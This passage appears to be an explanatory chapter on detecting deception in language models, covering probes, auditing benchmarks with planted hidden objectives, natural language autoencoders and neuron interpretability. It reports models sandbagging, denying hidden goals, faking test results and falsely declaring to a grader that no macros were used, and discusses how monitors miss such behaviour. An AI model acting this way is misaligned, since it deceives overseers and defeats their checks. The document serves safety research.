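Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and w·h is the sum of each activation times its weight. Training adjusts w and b to fit the labels but does not change the model.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) also tests a simpler probe, whose weights are the average activations for deceptive answers minus the average for honest ones. Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged (3, 1) for deceptive answers and (1, 1) for honest ones. The weights would be (2, 0), so the probe would ignore the second activation. Deceptive answers would score 6 on average and honest ones 2.

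Next, the researchers set a threshold that only a small share of honest answers exceed, such as 1 percent. Finally, they test the probe on kinds of deception absent from its training data, since developers can't collect examples of every lie a model might tell.

A lie can also extend over a long response, so a probe applied at one position may miss it. One solution is to add a follow-up question such as "Was your last response deceptive?", fill in the answer "No" for the model, and apply the probe to the activations at the end of that answer.

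### How much deception do probes catch?

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained several kinds of probe on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), they tested the probes on two situations outside the training data: one in which the model concealed insider trading, and one in which it sandbagged, or deliberately did badly on an evaluation. Logistic regression probes were best at separating deceptive responses from text unrelated to deception.

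Deception probes transfer better to some tests than to others. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) used Apollo's examples of role-played deception to train a probe on a smaller Llama model. The probe's AUROC was 0.87 on one insider-trading test, 0.71 on another and 0.61 on sandbagging, which is little better than guessing. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) cites other researchers who found that probes like Apollo's did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

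As with anomaly detectors, a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a high detection rate at a low false-alarm rate. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8 percent of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, but only 18.9 percent at 1 percent.

The best recent results come from the research group FAR.AI. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 163,000 transcripts of 28 kinds. In most of these, an assistant gives an honest or dishonest answer, then answers a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The more elaborate probes combine activations from six layers and many positions in the text.

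The probes were tested on agents doing ordinary computer work, some of which had secret instructions to carry out a side task the user hadn't asked for. The probes' highest AUROCs on the two sets of tasks were 0.987 and 0.980. The best language-model monitors that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning scored 0.977 and 0.976, and used far more compute. The probes' advantage was larger at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, where one probe on a large Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than a strong monitor.

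That 1 percent false-alarm rate applies to each step of an agent's work. If false alarms were independent, an honest agent would set off at least one in 63 percent of 100-step jobs (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The researchers also chose the threshold using the harmless steps in the test itself, so the rate could be higher on other work. For one set of tasks, they had to ask the agent specifically about "a hidden side task", because vaguer questions caused false alarms in long sessions. Developers may not know which question to ask if they don't know what an agent is hiding.

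The probes weren't simply detecting the secret instructions, because an agent's steps before it began the side task counted as harmless. But these agents were following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how well a probe would detect deception that serves a model's own goal.

### Are the examples really deception?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the examples needed to test a detector on strategic deception. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to give someone a false belief to achieve some goal. Their argument applies to any detector, not only probes.

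A behavior can deceive people without being a planned strategy. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden, may whine only because whining has got it outside before. A poker player who bluffs acts on a belief about what the opponent will think. Smith and colleagues suspect that many deceptive models are more like the dog. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

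Role-play is another source of doubt. In one test from a popular honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it wrote the scene like fiction, describing the agent's rigid posture and steady voice. When the researchers asked Gemini who would write prompts like those in the benchmark, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. If Gemini took the scene for fiction, it may not have been trying to deceive anyone. Smith and colleagues have the same doubt about Apollo's insider-trading test, in which the model plays a trading bot called Alpha.

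A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, it kept to that identity so firmly under questioning that they think it had come to believe the claim. Labeling its answers as lies would then train the probe on honest mistakes.

Some of these cases leave little doubt because the model writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive. But a probe tested only on such cases might be detecting the written plan rather than the intent to deceive, and developers most need a probe when there is no written plan. Training a model to hold a secret belief doesn't avoid the problem, since researchers must still verify that the model holds the belief.

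Smith and colleagues say that nobody can yet test whether probes work on strategic deception, though they don't predict that probes will fail. The lack of a test matters if developers are to delay a release because of a probe's result. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about studying agents in complex settings, where a model's actions can contradict its statements.

### Looking for lies instead of intentions

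Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid some of these problems by training probes to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes are false, whatever its intention. They accept three kinds of evidence that the model believes a statement is false: the conversation clearly contradicts it, the model answers differently once they remove some pressure to lie, or the model's training required it to learn the fact in question.

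For the third kind of evidence, the researchers could run a difficult test on eight versions of an open Qwen model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. If two versions deny the same goal in the same words, one may be lying and the other telling the truth, so nobody can tell which from the text alone. In one such pair, a probe separated lies from honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Across the eight versions, its AUROC was above 0.90 for five, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last.

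A much simpler method did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared to the probe's 0.908. The researchers asked each version whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to admitting and to denying a lie. Either these models were not hiding their goals very thoroughly, or the probe detected little that their own answers didn't already reveal.

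The probe's AUROC was 0.63 on the version that was supposed to do badly at mathematics on purpose. The researchers think this version may not have believed it had this goal, because the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behavior. Cooney and colleagues had warned of this problem after checking whether several families of test models held the beliefs researchers had tried to give them.

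Another version steered paying business customers toward a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs, but behaved normally with customers on the free plan. The probe caught 94 percent of its false denials with business customers, at a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, but only 2 percent with free customers, which is no better than chance. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopts for free customers may "believe" it has no hidden goal. If so, a model could pass a probe test before release and still have a motive that becomes active only in certain circumstances.

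This approach addresses the objection about belief better than the one about strategy. It also can't catch a model that misleads by saying something true. The coding agent's report that all the tests pass is true, even though the agent faked the result. To catch it, developers would have to ask whether it had repaired the program.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In an audit, the investigator doesn't know in advance what is wrong with the model. Samuel Marks and colleagues created a test case in 2025 by giving a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective. They trained it on documents about an invented paper that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal why. For example, it put chocolate in recipes and asked for tips.

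All of this model's odd habits serve the objective of exploiting the reward models' errors, so nothing in it is broken. To succeed, an auditor must discover that objective as well as the habits. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, note that success in earlier audits depended crucially on access to the training data, which contained the incriminating documents.

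*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and had been trained not to confess it. The auditor was an AI agent that could chat with the model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses at the planted behavior, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

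| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 percent |
| The model continues raw text, from prompts that a helper model writes | 58.0 percent |
| The model writes the user's next message, from similar prompts | 53.2 percent |
| The model completes answers that the helper has begun | 51.6 percent |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9 percent |
| Steering the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3 percent |

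The three best tools work only with the model's inputs and outputs. Interpretability tools helped mainly with models that had learned their behavior from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. For those models, the average success rate with five such tools was 46.9 percent, compared with 40.2 percent for chat alone. Sometimes a tool produced good evidence, but the auditor didn't use it, couldn't separate it from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion.

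This comparison may understate how useful interpretability is for catching a schemer. Some of the planted behaviors, including flattery, appear in ordinary answers, so an auditor may be able to find them through conversation alone. An auditor would find much less by chatting with a schemer that behaves well whenever anyone is looking.

### Putting activations into words

Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders in May 2026. The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector (the list of activations at one position in the text) and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the original vector. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which they measure as:

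Share of variance explained = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error / average squared distance from the mean vector)

A reconstructor that always produced the mean vector would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Anthropic's versions reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in theory develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

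Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports using the method to audit the model from the 2025 test. AI auditors with the method found the hidden objective in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, without access to the training data. Auditors without it succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. These figures aren't comparable with the AuditBench rates, because the models, auditors and standards of success were different.

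At those rates, ten independent attempts would include at least one success 72 to 80 percent of the time, but the auditor would still have to recognize which report was correct. The result also depended on which layer of the network the researchers examined. Descriptions from a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not the reward models behind them.

Some descriptions of a model's activations bear directly on whether it is following a strategy. During training, Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to complete a task without macros, which are small routines that automate steps. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program declaring that it had not. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, though the model's written output contained no such reasoning.

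Such a description is a hypothesis until someone tests it. When Anthropic tried the odd-number test on Claude Opus 4.6, the model gave the rewarded even numbers, as o3 had. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of its activations, changed "reward" to "penalty", and had the reconstructor turn both the original and the edited description back into activations. When they added the difference between the results to the model's own activations, the model gave odd numbers more often. This is good evidence that the model was acting on a representation of reward, although only in an artificial setting.

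The method makes mistakes, and in one case it described a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Its general themes are more reliable than its details, and claims that recur at several neighboring positions are more likely to be true. Researchers can check what it says about the text by reading the text, but they have no such check on claims about a model's intentions. The method also takes too much computation to monitor every word, since it produces hundreds of words or word fragments for each position it describes.

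### Does deception have its own parts?

Probes face the same doubt as mechanistic anomaly detection, because deceptive thinking may use the same parts of the model as honest thinking. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can notice the pattern, but the program may have no component for discovered attacks, because it finds each move through a general search. Deception could likewise come from general planning. A detector for planning would also flag harmless writing, since Claude Opus 4.6 plans ahead even when it writes a rhyming couplet, choosing "rabbit" as the last word of a line before it starts the line.

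Research with probes suggests that some of the same parts of a model are active when it lies and when it processes someone else's lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on transcripts written almost entirely by other models, yet the probes detected sabotage by the monitored agents themselves. In *AgentDecept*, the probe used GLM-4.7-Flash's activations as it processed transcripts of deception by another model, Gemini, so anything the probe detected was GLM's representation of the deception, not Gemini's intention to deceive.

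This overlap is useful for training, because researchers don't have to wait for a model to lie. But it could cause false alarms when a model helps someone investigate fraud or write a crime novel. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw similar false alarms when they looked for signs that Claude thought it was being tested. Their method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both conversations about designing tests.

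An average false-alarm rate can hide how often a deception detector flags honest conversations about deception. Suppose that 2 percent of a million honest conversations are about deception, and the detector flags 30 percent of those but only 0.1 percent of the rest. It raises 6,000 false alarms in the first group and 980 in the second. The overall rate is only 0.7 percent, but 86 percent of the false alarms fall on a small group of users, such as fraud investigators and novelists. A useful test would therefore include many honest conversations about lying, not just ordinary chat.

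A signal related to deception can also have an innocent cause. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a calculator rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions of its activations referred to deception, but only at the moment it gave the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. A second technique supported this conclusion by showing that the model relied mostly on an answer it had worked out before it used the calculator.

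Internal detectors of every kind can also fail against a model or an adversary that adapts to them.

### How readable are individual neurons?

If researchers could interpret a model's own parts, they would depend less on labeled examples and generated descriptions. Most had given up on interpreting individual neurons, which often seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore trained other networks, such as sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts.

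In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this had been mostly unnecessary. The essay, which Cammarata calls a working hypothesis, attributes much of the apparent confusion to flaws in early image models and weak tools for studying them. Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in language models have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons can describe a model's computation as compactly as the features of sparse autoencoders can.

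In November, Cammarata's colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) that neurons can usually be described concisely and that the descriptions help predict when the neurons will be active. They also switched off all but about the strongest 8 percent of neurons in the main parts of one model for each word or word fragment, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent.

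*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same standard to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the largest model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest (21.5 percent versus 37.9 percent), but about twenty times as many neurons in total. A person trying to follow the largest model's computation would still have far more to read.

Anthropic's fellows program tested the older objections by examining what each neuron adds to a model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron promotes the name "John" both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activates that neuron doesn't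 mention John, so a readable description can leave out what a neuron does.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomes the Goodfire results but recalls that researchers also wanted interpretability to reveal problems that nobody had foreseen. Labels for neurons help with this only up to a point. A model that is trying to please its grader and a model that is explaining to a student how grading works could both use a neuron labeled "grading". To tell the two apart, researchers have to trace how many neurons work together and what happens when they change the model's beliefs.

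Neurons already have some practical uses. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used them to detect harmful text without labeled examples. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but worse than trained classifiers. The researchers also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. This comparison requires an earlier copy of the model without the behavior. If a strategy developed gradually over a long period of reinforcement learning, researchers would first have to work out which saved copy came before it.
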